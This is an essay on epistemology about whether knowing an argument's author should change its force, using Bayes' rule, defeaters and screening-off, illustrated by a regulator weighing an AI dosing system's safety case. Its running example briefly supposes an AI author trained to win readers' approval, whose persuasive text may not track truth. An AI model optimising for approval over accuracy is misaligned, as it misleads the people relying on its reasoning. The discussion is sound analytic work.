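# Does knowing who or what produced an argument change how strongly it supports its conclusion?

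## The question and the terms it needs

An argument offers premises in support of a conclusion, so a reader can assess it without taking the author's word for the conclusion. Its source is the person, organisation or AI system that produced it, together with that producer's abilities, aims and way of working. Readers usually know something about the source, and philosophers disagree about what they should do with that knowledge. Some hold that readers should judge an argument by its content alone, while others think they must also weigh the author's competence and motives. The question belongs to epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, but judges, editors and regulators face it too, since much of their work involves acting on reasoning that someone else wrote.

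Suppose a regulator must decide whether a hospital may let an AI system adjust drug doses. She receives a ten-page safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for that use. Its author might be a careful analyst whose fee did not depend on her verdict, an advocate the developer hired to win approval, or an AI system whose training rewarded it for text that readers approved of. If the wording is identical in each case, should the document change the regulator's confidence that the system is safe by the same amount?

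She is the evaluator here, the person or system that decides how much an argument should change her view. Her question combines three that people often confuse: whether the argument is valid, how strongly its premises support its conclusion, and how much she in particular should change her view after reading it.

An argument is valid when its conclusion must be true if all its premises are. Validity is a relation between sentences, and the analyst's, the advocate's and the AI system's copies contain the same sentences, so the source cannot change it. This answers little of the question, because few arguments about the safety of a machine are valid. The philosopher John Pollock gives a simple example of the more usual kind in *Defeasible Reasoning*. He imagines someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, and concludes that all swans are white. This person must drop the conclusion after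 seeing a black swan in Australia, even though it is still true that the earlier swans were white. Such reasoning is defeasible, meaning that new information can overturn the conclusion without making any premise false. An author can always make such an argument valid by adding a premise ("if the system passes these trials, it is safe"), but a reader who doubted the argument will then doubt the added premise.

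Support comes in degrees. Two thousand trouble-free trials support the claim that the system rarely gives a dangerous dose more strongly than twenty do. The disagreement about sources begins with what support depends on. On one view, it is a relation between the premises and the conclusion alone, so the author's name is irrelevant. On another, it also depends on everything else the reader knows, including how the author came to report these two thousand trials and not others.

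The evidential force of an argument is how much meeting it should change an evaluator's confidence in its conclusion. This depends on the evaluator as well as on the text. If the regulator worked through the same ten pages last month, reading them again today should not change her confidence, although the premises support the conclusion as well as they ever did. *The Social Epistemology of Argument*, a chapter written in 1985, has a more extreme case, in which the premises entail the conclusion but only one super-expert in the world could see that they do. Such an argument is valid, but for nearly every audience it is not cogent. So a valid argument can have little evidential force for an evaluator, even before anyone considers who wrote it.

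### Argument and testimony

Testimony is a claim that someone accepts because someone else asserts it. *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (Hinchman 2005) distinguishes two very different ways a speaker can give a listener reasons, by influencing the evidence available to the listener or by inviting the listener's trust.

In *Testimony as Speech Act, Testimony as Source*, Graham lays out a common reconstruction of how a hearer comes to believe a speaker. The speaker wants the hearer to believe something. She is honest, so she must believe it herself, and she is competent, so she must have a reason for it. The hearer concludes that there is a reason to believe it, and does. On this account, the belief has no support without the steps about the speaker's honesty and competence. Graham also discusses a hearer who skips those steps. To pass the time at an event, he counts the speakers, and the tenth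 opens by announcing that she is the tenth speaker of the day. He believes what she said because of his own count, not because he believes her. Much like him, a reader who has checked every line of a proof can accept its conclusion without relying on the author.

Almost all philosophers agree that the source of testimony matters, and they disagree mainly about what a hearer needs before believing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes reductionists, who require the hearer to have positive reasons for thinking the testimony reliable, and non-reductionists, who grant a presumptive right to believe what people say. On both views, the hearer's belief is no longer justified once they have an unanswered reason to think the report false or unlikely to be true.

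Like most real arguments, the ten pages probably contain some testimony. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) gives the example of a particle-physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years and collecting the data perhaps 50 more, after which one regional group spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the results. Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the article, and an outside reader is in a worse position to know than any of them. Hardwig adds that most footnotes citing other work are appeals to authority, and that a researcher who uses one to establish a premise is in the position of a layman within her own field.

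*The Social Epistemology of Argument* argues that a reader often cannot check an argument's premises for herself. They may report events at times and places closed to her, or belong to a speciality that the author knows far better than she does. She then depends on the author's word, so facts about the author's trustworthiness bear on whether she should accept the premises. Textbook treatments of logic instead assess the premises and conclusion apart from their setting, as though the reader were thinking alone and could check each claim.

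The regulator's document contains many claims that she must take on trust. Suppose page three reports two thousand trials, none of which she observed, in which the system never recommended a dangerous dose. Page six cites published work on similar systems, which she has not read and might not be able to judge. Page nine lists seven ways in which the system could harm a patient and states that there are no others. This claim of completeness is probably the hardest to check, because she would have to search for an eighth way herself, with the skill of someone who builds these systems. The rest of the argument is that if the trials went as described and the list is complete, then the system is probably safe enough. She can assess that reasoning without knowing the author, but most of what would change her mind depends on whether those two conditions hold.

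This narrows the dispute to the parts of an argument that a reader can check, or believes she can, since hardly anyone thinks she should ignore the source of premises she cannot check. Hardwig thought that bias and bad faith matter less among peers than between expert and layman, because peers can test each other's arguments and will detect cheating. On this view, the relevance of the source depends on the reader's competence. That seems right, but it leaves open how good her testing has to be and whether she can tell when it is good enough.

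### Bayes' rule

Probability theory gives a way to say how far a piece of evidence should move someone. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a claim with a probability of 50% has odds of 1 to 1 and a claim with a probability of 90% has odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule then reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

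The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a convincing text in favour of a claim appears with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. The Bayes factor is then 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. An evaluator who began at even odds ends at 8 to 1, a probability of 8/9, or about 89%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 100 true claims and 100 false ones, 80 of the true and 10 of the false come with a convincing text, so 80 of the 90 convincing texts argue for something true.

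The final odds depend as much on the starting odds as on the factor. An evaluator who gave the claim only a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) before reading the same text would apply the same factor of 8 and end at odds of 8 to 9, or about 47%. Her estimate has risen a lot, but she still thinks the claim is slightly more likely to be false than true.

In *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, Hahn and Oaksford (2006) propose that this kind of calculation could supply a general standard for how strong an argument is. They write the theorem in probabilities rather than odds, which doesn't change the results. One of their examples has the same form as page three of the regulator's document. It argues that a drug is not toxic because no toxic effects were observed. Hahn and Oaksford say that this pattern, which logic books list as a fallacy called the argument from ignorance, can be weak or strong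 depending on the test. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmless drug always passes. A pass then multiplies the odds that the drug is harmless by only about 1.05 if a toxic drug would pass 95 times in 100, but by 20 if a toxic drug would pass 5 times in 100. The argument is worded the same way in both cases. On this approach, strength is a matter of degree and depends more on the probabilities than on the argument's form.

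Hardwig would object to part of this vocabulary. In his view, a layman who learns that an expert has good evidence for a claim gains a good reason to believe it but no evidence that it is true, since the case for the claim is no stronger after the layman hears of it. He concedes that this depends on delicate questions about the concept of evidence. In the Bayesian sense, evidence for a claim is anything more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, and an expert's endorsement normally qualifies. The disagreement matters less here because Hardwig agrees that the layman can rationally believe the claim, and the regulator has to decide what to believe.

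Deciding what counts as the evidence causes more trouble. It could be the facts stated in the premises, that two thousand trials found no dangerous dose, or it could be the fact that the regulator has received a text this convincing. The figures 0.8 and 0.1 apply to the second, and to estimate them she would have to think about how such texts are produced.

### Defeaters

A defeater is information that removes or weakens the justification for a belief. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, restates a division of defeaters into two kinds that he had introduced about thirty years earlier. If P is a defeasible reason for Q, a rebutting defeater is a reason to think Q false. For example, a black swan is a rebutting defeater for the belief that all swans are white because it conclusively shows that the belief is false.

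An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the grounds do not support the conclusion in a particular case, and it leaves open whether the conclusion is true. In Pollock's example, an object looks red, which is a reason to believe that it is red. Then I learn that red lights are shining on it, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not. I no longer have that reason, or at least I can no longer rely on it. But I have learned nothing to suggest that the object is some other colour, because red things look red in red light too. Learning about the lights makes me doubt that the object would look red only if it were red. Theories differ over exactly how undercutting works, but the distinction itself is widely used.

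Pollock also applies it to an informant. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that not all swans are white. Simon, whom I regard as very reliable, tells me that Herbert is incompetent. This takes away my reason for believing Herbert, but it gives me no reason to think that all swans are white, since an incompetent ornithologist can be right by accident.

Information can also count against a premise. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeaters in Epistemology*, Mark believes that his computer has a hardware fault because his wife says that Peter, an expert, told her so. He then learns that she heard it from John, who knows little about computers. The diagnosis may still be correct, but one of Mark's reasons for accepting it was false.

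A report that the same system gave a patient a dangerous dose last week would be a rebutting defeater for the regulator's conclusion that it is safe enough. Proof that nobody ran the two thousand trials would show that one of the document's premises is false. But she might learn only that an AI system wrote the document, and that its training rewarded readers' approval. That is no reason to think the dosing system dangerous, so it does not rebut her conclusion. It looks more like an undercutting defeater, as in the cases of the red lamps and Simon's remark about Herbert. Herbert gave only testimony, though, while the regulator has ten pages of reasoning, some of which she can check. People disagree about whether information about an author can undercut that reasoning too.

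### Three positions

On one view, the source of a fully stated argument is irrelevant, because once a reader has the premises and the steps, knowing who or what produced them tells her nothing more about the conclusion. On a second view, facts about the source can undercut an argument, which means they can remove her reason to accept the conclusion without giving her a reason to reject it. On a third view, every argument is evidence produced by some process, and how much it should change her confidence in the conclusion depends on how much more likely that process is to produce such an argument if the conclusion is true than if it is false.

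## The view that a fully stated argument makes its source irrelevant

The two main reasons for thinking that a reader can ignore the source of a fully stated argument come from logic and probability theory. In logic, an argument is good or bad because of its premises and how they bear on its conclusion, and neither changes when someone else presents it. The reason from probability theory concerns how much a reader can still learn from an author's expertise after understanding the author's reasons.

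### Good arguments can change hands

Bowell and Kingsbury (2013), in *Virtue and Argument*, defend an agent-neutral account of good argument, on which an argument for a claim is good if its premises give sufficient justification for believing that the claim is true or highly probable. This definition doesn't mention the person arguing. Their opponents, virtue theorists of argument, think that an argument is good because the person presenting it has argued well, showing traits such as honesty and open-mindedness. Bowell and Kingsbury reverse this explanation, holding that people argue well when they present good arguments.

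Suppose the chief executive of a brewing company argues that the legal drinking age should stay where it is. He has an obvious interest in the conclusion, but Bowell and Kingsbury say that we should evaluate his argument on its merits rather than reject it solely for that reason. If we have good reason to believe the premises, and they make the conclusion certain or very likely, no fact about him makes the argument bad.

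A person can present a good argument without understanding it. Bowell and Kingsbury imagine someone who has merely learned to recite a valid syllogism with true premises, and someone else who mistakenly thinks her own premises are false. They say that such people have put forward a good argument by accident. By contrast, a person who arrives at a true belief by accident does not have knowledge. If the reciter can't see that the syllogism is valid, she should not be persuaded by it, but a listener who understands it and has good reason to believe the premises should be. The same would apply to an argument from an AI system, whether or not the system understands anything.

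A virtue theorist could insist that accidental arguments are not good ones. Bowell and Kingsbury reply that, on this view, two people who gave the same sentences in support of the same conclusion would be presenting different arguments. They prefer an account on which anyone can reuse someone else's good argument and be confident that it is still good. This relies on Biro and Siegel's distinction between an argument, an abstract object made up of propositions, and the act of arguing, in which a person asserts those propositions. Much of education depends on reusing arguments in this way. A student who learns Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes does not need to find out whether Euclid was honest. Some virtue theorists remain unconvinced, and Aberdein (2023) argues that the virtues are enough for evaluating arguments.

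I think Bowell and Kingsbury are right about what makes an argument good, but a reader can be unsure whether a given argument is good. They accept that the arguer's honesty matters wherever we believe a premise only because the arguer asserted it. So the reuse argument shows that the source does not change an argument's quality, but showing that it should not change a reader's confidence either requires some probability theory.

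### How an argument can screen off its author

In the essay *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007), the writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a man named Arthur who hears surprising claims from four people. Barry is a famous geologist, and Charles is a fourteen-year-old with a long arrest record and occasional psychotic episodes. Each makes a claim about rocks without giving reasons. Arthur thinks Barry's claim is 90% likely to be true and Charles's 10%. David and Ernie each make a claim about physics and give what they say is their best explanation. David's explanation is detailed and has references, while Ernie's involves several leaps of faith. Arthur gives David's claim 90% and Ernie's 10%.

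So far, authority (by which Yudkowsky means trusted expertise) and argument seem to count equally. Arthur then asks everyone for what they left out. Barry and Charles give equally good technical cases, with references that check out, and David and Ernie turn out to have much the same credentials. Yudkowsky says that if Arthur can understand all the technical material, he should still find David far more believable than Ernie, but Barry should now have at most a minor advantage over Charles. An expert's reputation adds little once someone fully knows the arguments, but a person who knows only that an expert believes a claim still wants to hear the arguments for it.

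Yudkowsky uses a garden sprinkler to explain screening off, in which knowing one fact stops a second fact from changing the probability of a claim. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, and while it is running there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. If we know only that it is night, the chance that the pavement is slippery is 9%. If we know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night doesn't change it, because night matters only through its effect on the sprinkler.

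For arguments and experts, Yudkowsky draws a similar chain:

truth → quality of the argument → expert belief

True claims tend to have good arguments in their favour, and experts tend to believe what good arguments support. An expert's belief is therefore a sign that good arguments exist, even if Arthur has no idea what they are, and good arguments are a sign of truth. But if Arthur already knows how good the argument is, he has no use for a sign of it. In symbols,

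P(truth | argument, expert) = P(truth | argument)

where the bar means "given". The probability that the claim is true, given the argument and the expert's belief, is the same as its probability given the argument alone.

The invented figures from the earlier Bayes' rule example also illustrate this. Arthur starts at even odds, and a good argument turns up with probability 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.1 if it is false. Suppose the expert accepts the claim with probability 0.9 if there is a good argument for it and 0.2 if there isn't. These last two figures are the same whether the claim is true or false, because the argument is the expert's only evidence.

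| What Arthur knows | If true | If false | Bayes factor | His confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The expert accepts the claim | 0.76 | 0.27 | about 2.8 | 74% |
| The argument is good | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 89% |
| The argument is good and the expert accepts the claim | 0.72 | 0.09 | 8 | 89% |
| The argument is good and the expert rejects the claim | 0.08 | 0.01 | 8 | 89% |

Before Arthur hears the argument, the expert's opinion moves him from 50% to 74%. Once he knows that the argument is good, he stays at 89% whatever the expert thinks. The expert's 0.9 multiplies both 0.8 and 0.1, so it cancels when Arthur divides one by the other.

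### What the equality needs

The equality holds only if Arthur can follow every step. Yudkowsky says that otherwise a technical argument is just "impressive noises", and whether Arthur should believe it depends a great deal on who is speaking. Even a short argument can be hard to follow. Bowell and Kingsbury discuss the Monty Hall puzzle, in which a game-show contestant picks one of three doors, one of which hides a prize. The host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door with no prize behind it and offers her the chance to switch. The contestant should switch, because her first choice still has a one-in-three chance of being right, which leaves two chances in three for the remaining door. Bowell and Kingsbury imagine a person who can see this just after someone explains it but has lost track of the reasons ten minutes later. Since she can't evaluate the argument herself, it is reasonable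 for her to accept the conclusion because experts tell her that the argument is watertight.

Arthur also needs a reason, independent of the author's word, to accept each premise. In Yudkowsky's story, he looks up the references. He can rely on authorities, because an argument can cite the experts its author relied on. Arthur then has to assess those experts' reliability as part of the case, but the author's own standing can still become irrelevant.

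The hardest condition to meet is probably that nothing relevant is missing. Yudkowsky says we can ignore Ernie's credentials if we really believe he has given us his best argument, with every step he took and all the support he considered. But Arthur has only Ernie's word for that. Unless the argument is a proof, an omitted fact could undermine it even if every premise is true, and Bowell and Kingsbury agree that the arguer's character can matter for this reason. One commenter on *Argument Screens Off Authority* pointed out that people often present only a small fraction of what convinced them. Another noticed that "argument quality" in the chain stands for two things, the reasons that persuaded the expert and the reasons she gives Arthur. If these differ, Arthur has not seen everything her belief depends on, so her belief can still be evidence for him.

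Yudkowsky concedes that in practice nobody can avoid relying on authority entirely. Good authorities are more likely to know of any counterevidence, and a lesser authority can't make up for this by presenting the evidence they did consider. Reducing an argument to pure mathematics is also very hard, and judging the steps that aren't purely mathematical may take intuitions that come only with thirty years' experience. He would therefore give slightly more credence to a statement about probability by E. T. Jaynes, a physicist who wrote a well-known book on the subject, than to the same statement by himself. He thinks stronger arguments easily outweigh this advantage, and mentions that he had found a minor error in one of Jaynes's books.

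"Slightly" may understate how much unknown counterevidence can matter. Suppose the expert sometimes knows of contrary findings that the argument leaves out. When the argument seems good, she now accepts the claim with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.6 if it is false. Her agreement raises Arthur's confidence only from 89% to about 93%, much as Yudkowsky would expect. But if she rejects the claim, the Bayes factor for everything Arthur knows is (0.8 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.4) = 1, and he is back at 50%. He should ask her why, because if she tells him the contrary findings, he can assess them himself and no longer needs to rely on her reputation.

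Some subjects have too much evidence for one person to check. In the comments on his essay, Yudkowsky gave global warming as a case where readers should not apply his advice. He wrote that so many different observations bear on it that people who try to check the evidence themselves will do even worse than people who try to decide which authority to trust.

### Running the argument the other way

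One commenter liked the essay's conclusion but found nothing in the essay to support it. The commenter wrote that rearranging some of the words would give an equally plausible argument that authority screens off evidence. Yudkowsky had assumed that evidence causes authorities' beliefs, which seemed to the commenter to be the point he needed to prove. Another commenter replied that experts often change their beliefs because of the evidence, but their beliefs never change the evidence.

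The objector is right that the chain is an assumption. If the chain were truth → expert belief → argument, the expert's belief would make the argument irrelevant. But the two chains describe different situations, and we can often find out which one we are in. The reversed chain fits an expert who learns the truth in some way that is not in her argument, and writes the argument afterwards. For example, a mathematician may be sure of a theorem long before she can prove it. Yudkowsky's chain fits an expert who believes the claim because of the argument and then shows the argument to Arthur. In the table, her acceptance alone raises Arthur's confidence to 74%, and seeing that the argument is good raises it further to 89%, so her belief does not make the argument irrelevant.

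The kind of argument also matters. If the mathematician eventually finds a proof, and Arthur has checked it and knows its premises are true, the theorem is true however she first came to believe it. The causal order of belief and argument matters only when the argument could be as good as it looks and still have a false conclusion.

In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann defends a more careful version of the reversed claim. He argues that when a layperson recognises someone as an expert, the expert's judgment screens off the layperson's own reasons on the subject, so she should no longer use them. His reason is that the expert is more reliable and has typically already considered all the relevant evidence, including the layperson's. Grundmann describes a student in an introductory logic course who finds an argument clearly invalid. His instructor, who is in too much of a hurry to explain, says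 it is valid, and Grundmann thinks the student should accept her verdict. Yudkowsky could agree, since the student evidently can't follow the argument. They would disagree about a reader who can follow every step but is still less reliable than the expert. Grundmann would have this reader set her own assessment aside, whereas Yudkowsky would have her mostly rely on it.

In *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, Weatherson (2009) gives a general argument against letting judgments replace evidence. If a person's judgment screens off the evidence she based it on, then the judgment is all she has left to go on. She presumably forms a new judgment on that basis, which should screen off the earlier one, and so on until she has no usable evidence. Weatherson thinks the natural place to stop is with the original evidence. For example, someone who knows that a basket contains two apples, two oranges and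 no other fruit should go on believing that it contains four pieces, even if an equally confident peer says five. The regress counts against the idea that a judgment automatically makes the reasons behind it redundant. It does not refute Grundmann, whose layperson defers to someone more reliable than herself and need not replace that person's judgment with another.

### When the conditions hold

If a reader can follow every step of an argument, has good reason to accept each premise without relying on the author's word, and knows that nothing relevant is missing, then learning who wrote it should not change her confidence in the conclusion. If the regulator were in this position and had reached 89%, she should stay at 89% whether the author turned out to be a careful analyst, a paid advocate or an AI system trained to win approval. A weak argument should still move her only a little, whoever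 wrote it. She can also still use the source beforehand to decide which arguments are worth reading.

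## How undercutting defeaters work

A regulator reviewing a real safety case rarely meets all these conditions. She takes some premises on trust, can't be sure that nothing relevant is missing, and may have misjudged a step. On the undercutting view, what she learns about the author can then remove her reason to accept the conclusion.

### Pollock's account

Pollock and Joseph Cruz (1999) define a mental state as a reason to believe something if a person could become justified in believing it on the basis of that state. The reason is prima facie, or defeasible, if the person could gain further information, called a defeater, that would stop it from justifying the belief.

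An undercutting defeater has this effect because it casts doubt on the link between the reason and the conclusion. If P is the reason and Q the conclusion, the defeater is a reason to doubt that P would be true only if Q were true. Pollock also describes it more briefly as a reason to think that P does not guarantee Q in the present circumstances. "Guarantee" is a strong word for the support that a defeasible reason gives, but McGrath (2021), in *Undercutting Defeat*, thinks the word matters little because the undercutters in question are reasons to deny even that P strongly supports Q.

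People reach defeaters by reasoning too, so other information can defeat them in turn. In Pollock's swan example, someone who has seen only white swans concludes that all swans are white. Herbert reports that not all swans are white, which rebuts her conclusion. Simon then tells her that Herbert is incompetent, which undercuts Herbert's report. Pollock says that this reinstates her original argument, so she may again believe that all swans are white, even though Simon has told her nothing about swans.

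Learning about a source can therefore strengthen the support for a conclusion as well as weaken it. Suppose a critic's report that the dosing system is dangerous has made the regulator doubt the safety case. If she learns that the critic invented his data, the safety case again supports its conclusion as strongly as it did before she read the report.

Sometimes two attacks cancel each other. For example, Jones says that Smith is untrustworthy, and Smith says the same about Jones. If we know nothing else about either of them, Pollock thinks we should accept neither claim, since each rests only on the word of someone the other person calls untrustworthy.

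Pollock once treated defeat as all or nothing, so that a defeater weaker than the argument it opposed had no effect. By 2001, he had changed his mind after considering lotteries. Suppose ticket 1 has a one-in-a-million chance of winning. If every other ticket is more than 100,000 times as likely to win, we can confidently conclude that ticket 1 will lose. If the others are only about eleven times as likely to win, the conclusion may still be reasonable, but it is less well justified, because there is now a better argument that ticket 1 will win. Each of the other tickets will very probably lose, and one ticket has to win. Pollock calls defeaters that only weaken a conclusion diminishers. On his revised account, if an argument has strength x and the counterargument has strength y, the conclusion keeps a justification of x − y, or zero if y is at least as large as x.

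### Whether undercutting needs a belief about one's own belief

Sturgeon argues in *Undercutting Defeat & Edgington's Burglar* that Pollock misdescribed how undercutting works. In McGrath's simplified version of one of Sturgeon's counterexamples, a woman tests whether some milk has gone off. She thinks she is judging it by taste, but she is really judging it by smell. Someone she trusts then tells her, wrongly, that she is having random hallucinations of smell. This gives her a reason to think that her experience of the smell doesn't guarantee that the milk is fine, which is all that Pollock's definition requires of an undercutter. But Sturgeon thinks she can rationally go on believing that the milk is fine, because as far as she knows her judgment has nothing to do with smell.

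Sturgeon concludes that doubts about a source undercut a belief only when the person also thinks her belief rests on that source, whether or not it actually does. He thinks philosophers have overlooked this because people so routinely keep track of where their beliefs come from.

To show this, Sturgeon borrows a thought experiment from an unpublished paper by the philosopher Dorothy Edgington. A burglar plans to check a house for an alarm and break in only if there isn't one. Before he looks, his expectation about whether he will break in depends on whether the house has an alarm. After he seems to see one, it no longer does, because the alarm could influence his decision only through what he saw, and he has finished looking. Sturgeon argues that the burglar can make this adjustment only if he has registered that his new belief about the alarm came from looking.

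If Sturgeon is right, undercutting and rebutting work in fundamentally different ways, since evidence that a conclusion is false counts against it whatever a person thinks about the origin of her belief. Casullo (2018), in *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters*, denies this difference. In the argument that McGrath quotes, Casullo imagines a person with one source that supports a claim and another that supports its denial equally strongly. If she can lose her justification without believing that the sources are equally strong, Casullo sees no reason to require a similar belief for undercutting. Melis (2014), in *Understanding Undermining Defeat*, is closer to Sturgeon. He argues that undercutting information prompts a person to reflect on how she formed her belief, while rebutting information need not.

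McGrath thinks that each side is right about different beliefs. He defends Pollock on beliefs inferred from other beliefs, using an example that Sturgeon also discusses. A pollster asks 1,000 randomly chosen voters in Texas how they will vote. She finds that 87% say Republican and infers that roughly 87% of Texans will vote Republican. Then she learns that the respondents chose their answers by flipping a coin. She should give up the inference, even if she has never thought about what her belief rests on. If she wrongly believed that she had reached the figure in some other way, learning about the coin flips would still undercut the reasoning she actually used.

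McGrath's explanation is that one shouldn't infer a conclusion from a premise when one has good reason to doubt that the premise supports it. It would be incoherent for the pollster to conclude from her respondents' answers that 87% of Texans will vote Republican, and then to add that those answers don't support this conclusion. The milk taster, by contrast, forms her belief in response to an experience, without inferring it from any premise about smell. A doubt about smell gives her no reason to drop the belief until she realises that she relied on smell. She then has reason to think that her own belief rests on something unreliable, which McGrath calls higher-order defeat.

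McGrath's verdict about inferences is the part that matters for arguments. A reader who accepts a conclusion because of the premises has made an inference, so information about the source can undercut that inference as directly as the coin flips undercut the poll. McGrath would say the same about premises the reader takes on trust. A speaker's insincerity matters because an insincere speaker could easily have said the same thing if it were false, and a hearer can see this without thinking about her own mind. McGrath takes this as a sign that believing testimony is itself a kind of inference. Philosophers who think testimony can justify belief without inference would have to explain the defeat differently, but they still accept that it occurs.

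### Undercutting in terms of probability

Pollock thinks that an argument is as strong as its weakest premise or step, however many it has. He denies that this strength is a probability, because then nobody could rely on a long argument. A hundred independent premises that are each 99% likely have only a 37% chance of all being true, yet an engineer will use a hundred measurements to work out the size of a girder.

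This example doesn't apply well to safety cases. A slightly inaccurate measurement rarely makes a girder unsafe, since engineers allow a margin for error, but a single false premise about how a dosing system can fail may kill someone. The regulator should probably let small doubts add up, which is a reason to describe undercutting in terms of probability.

Let H be the conclusion, E the evidence for it and D a possible defeater. The Bayes factor of E is P(E | H) / P(E | not-H). Once the regulator knows D, she should use the corresponding figure for cases in which D is true:

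P(E | H and D) / P(E | not-H and D)

If E supported H and this second figure is lower than the first, D has reduced the support that E gives H. D is a pure undercutter if it does this without itself counting against H. In the simplest case, D is equally likely whether H is true or false, so learning D alone would not change the probability of H. A rebutting defeater is more likely if H is false than if it is true, so it lowers the probability of H on its own. Some information both rebuts and undercuts. The regulator's final odds are her starting odds multiplied by the Bayes factor of D and then by the Bayes factor of E given D.

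Suppose the regulator is initially 50% confident that the dosing system is safe enough. As in the earlier example, a convincing safety case appears with probability 0.8 if the system is safe and 0.1 if it isn't, so reading one raises her confidence to 89%. The table shows her confidence if she also learns something else. All the figures are invented.

| What else she learns | Bayes factor of this information | Bayes factor of the safety case | Her confidence |
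|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | none | 8 | 89% |
| The author can write an equally convincing case for any system | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| The author can write a convincing case for 80% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| A hospital reports a dangerous dose | 1/4 | 8 | 67% |
| The developer replaced its analyst with a hired advocate | 1/2 | 2 | 50% |

Learning that the author can write an equally convincing case for any system undercuts the safety case completely and returns the regulator to 50%, where she started. Learning that the author succeeds with 40% of unsafe systems undercuts it only partly and leaves her at 67%. The hospital's report also leaves her at 67%, but it is a rebutting defeater, so the safety case is as good as it was before. If she set the safety case aside, she would be at 50% knowing only who had written it, but at 20% having seen the hospital's report.

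The news about the hired advocate does both. Suppose developers hire an advocate for 20% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones, perhaps because their own analysts are less willing to defend the unsafe ones. Learning that this developer hired one would lower the regulator's confidence to 33% before she read the document. Suppose also that the advocate can write a convincing case for 80% of safe systems and 40% of unsafe ones. Reading the document would then bring her confidence back to 50%, whereas a document from the original analyst would have raised it to 89%.

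A pure undercutter usually can't lower the regulator's confidence below where it started, because it only removes support that the evidence gave her. But some information about sources can turn evidence for a claim into evidence against it. In one of Pollock's examples, Brown says that the president of Fredonia has been assassinated, and then Smith says so too. A second report would normally make the story more credible, but Pollock imagines a community in which speakers tend to confirm each other's statements only when those statements are fabricated. A listener who learns that Brown and Smith belong to this community should trust the story less after hearing Smith than she did after hearing only Brown.

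However, evidence can come to support a claim less without being undercut. Once Arthur knew that the argument was good, the expert's opinion no longer added anything. The argument didn't count against the claim, so the probabilistic test would classify it as an undercutter of her opinion. But Arthur had learned nothing bad about the expert, and her opinion had only become redundant. In *Defeaters and Disqualifiers*, Muñoz (2018) argues for a separate category of facts that make another reason idle without rebutting or undercutting it, as direct testimony sometimes does to less direct testimony. So to tell whether evidence has been undercut, we also need to know why it now gives less support.

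### Whether a reader has to believe a defeater

A regulator might refuse to believe that an author is unreliable despite excellent evidence, or she might distrust an author for no good reason. According to an influential account by the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, either response can make her belief in the author's conclusion unjustified. Graham and Lyons set out and reject this account in *The Structure of Defeat*.

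On Lackey's account, a doxastic defeater is a doubt or belief a person has which indicates that another of her beliefs is false or unreliably formed. The defeater itself need not be true or justified. A normative defeater is a doubt or belief of this kind that she doesn't have but should, given her evidence. In Lackey's example, a generally reliable optometrist mistakenly tells Alice that her eyesight is almost completely unreliable, and she dismisses this for no good reason. Walking out of his office, she sees a car accident and correctly believes that one has happened. Lackey thinks this belief is not justified, because Alice ought to have accepted the diagnosis.

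Graham and Lyons deny that unjustified beliefs can be defeaters. They imagine someone who believes a claim on very strong evidence and then, through wishful thinking or a brain tumour, comes to believe something that rules it out. Her beliefs now conflict, so she should give one up, but it need not be the one with strong evidence. Graham and Lyons compare her to a person who irrationally believes that a tank of piranhas is a hologram. Putting a hand in the tank makes sense relative to that belief, but it still isn't rational.

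This also casts doubt on another of Sturgeon's counterexamples to Pollock. Sturgeon describes a person who presupposes, for no reason, that the way things look to her is not due to the way they are. Something then looks red to her. Sturgeon says that her presupposition undercuts the belief that it is red, even though Pollock's definition requires a reason and she has none. By Graham and Lyons's reasoning, she should drop the presupposition and believe that the thing is red.

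They agree with Lackey that Alice's belief about the accident is not justified, but they think the optometrist's report is enough to explain why, without adding that Alice had a duty to believe it. Adding such a duty causes problems in other cases. Suppose Edwina phones David from outdoors and says it is raining. Fiona then phones from outdoors and says it isn't, and David has no reason to trust one over the other. He should stop believing that it is raining. On Lackey's account, Fiona's call could have this effect only if David ought to believe that it is not raining, but clearly he should believe neither claim.

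Graham and Lyons seem right on both points. If the regulator thinks, without evidence, that every argument written by an AI system is worthless, her opinion gives her no reason to discount the safety case. But if she has good evidence that this author invents test results, that evidence counts against the safety case whether or not she accepts it.

Other philosophers use "normative defeater" for evidence that a person doesn't have but should, such as an unread letter under her doormat. Suppose the regulator never opened a disclosure in her files that the author's fee depended on approval. Graham and Lyons count only information already available to a person's own thinking, so an unopened encyclopedia doesn't justify her in believing everything in it. On this account, the unread disclosure doesn't undercut the regulator's belief, although she may have done her job badly by not reading it.

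They also allow availability to come in degrees. They consider Chuck, who believes that he has never owned a weapon, but whose parents gave him throwing stars for a birthday in the 1980s. They suggest that his belief loses much of its justification if a few seconds' thought would bring the gift to mind, and little if he would remember it only after great effort. The same could apply to a regulator who half remembers that an earlier safety case by the same author was misleading.

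### What source information can undercut

Information about the author can affect the regulator's reasoning in at least four places. The simplest is a premise she takes on trust. If she learns that the document's author has invented test results before, she can no longer rely on the document as evidence that the two thousand trials took place. The trials may still have happened, and if the hospital sends her its own records of them, she can accept the premise again.

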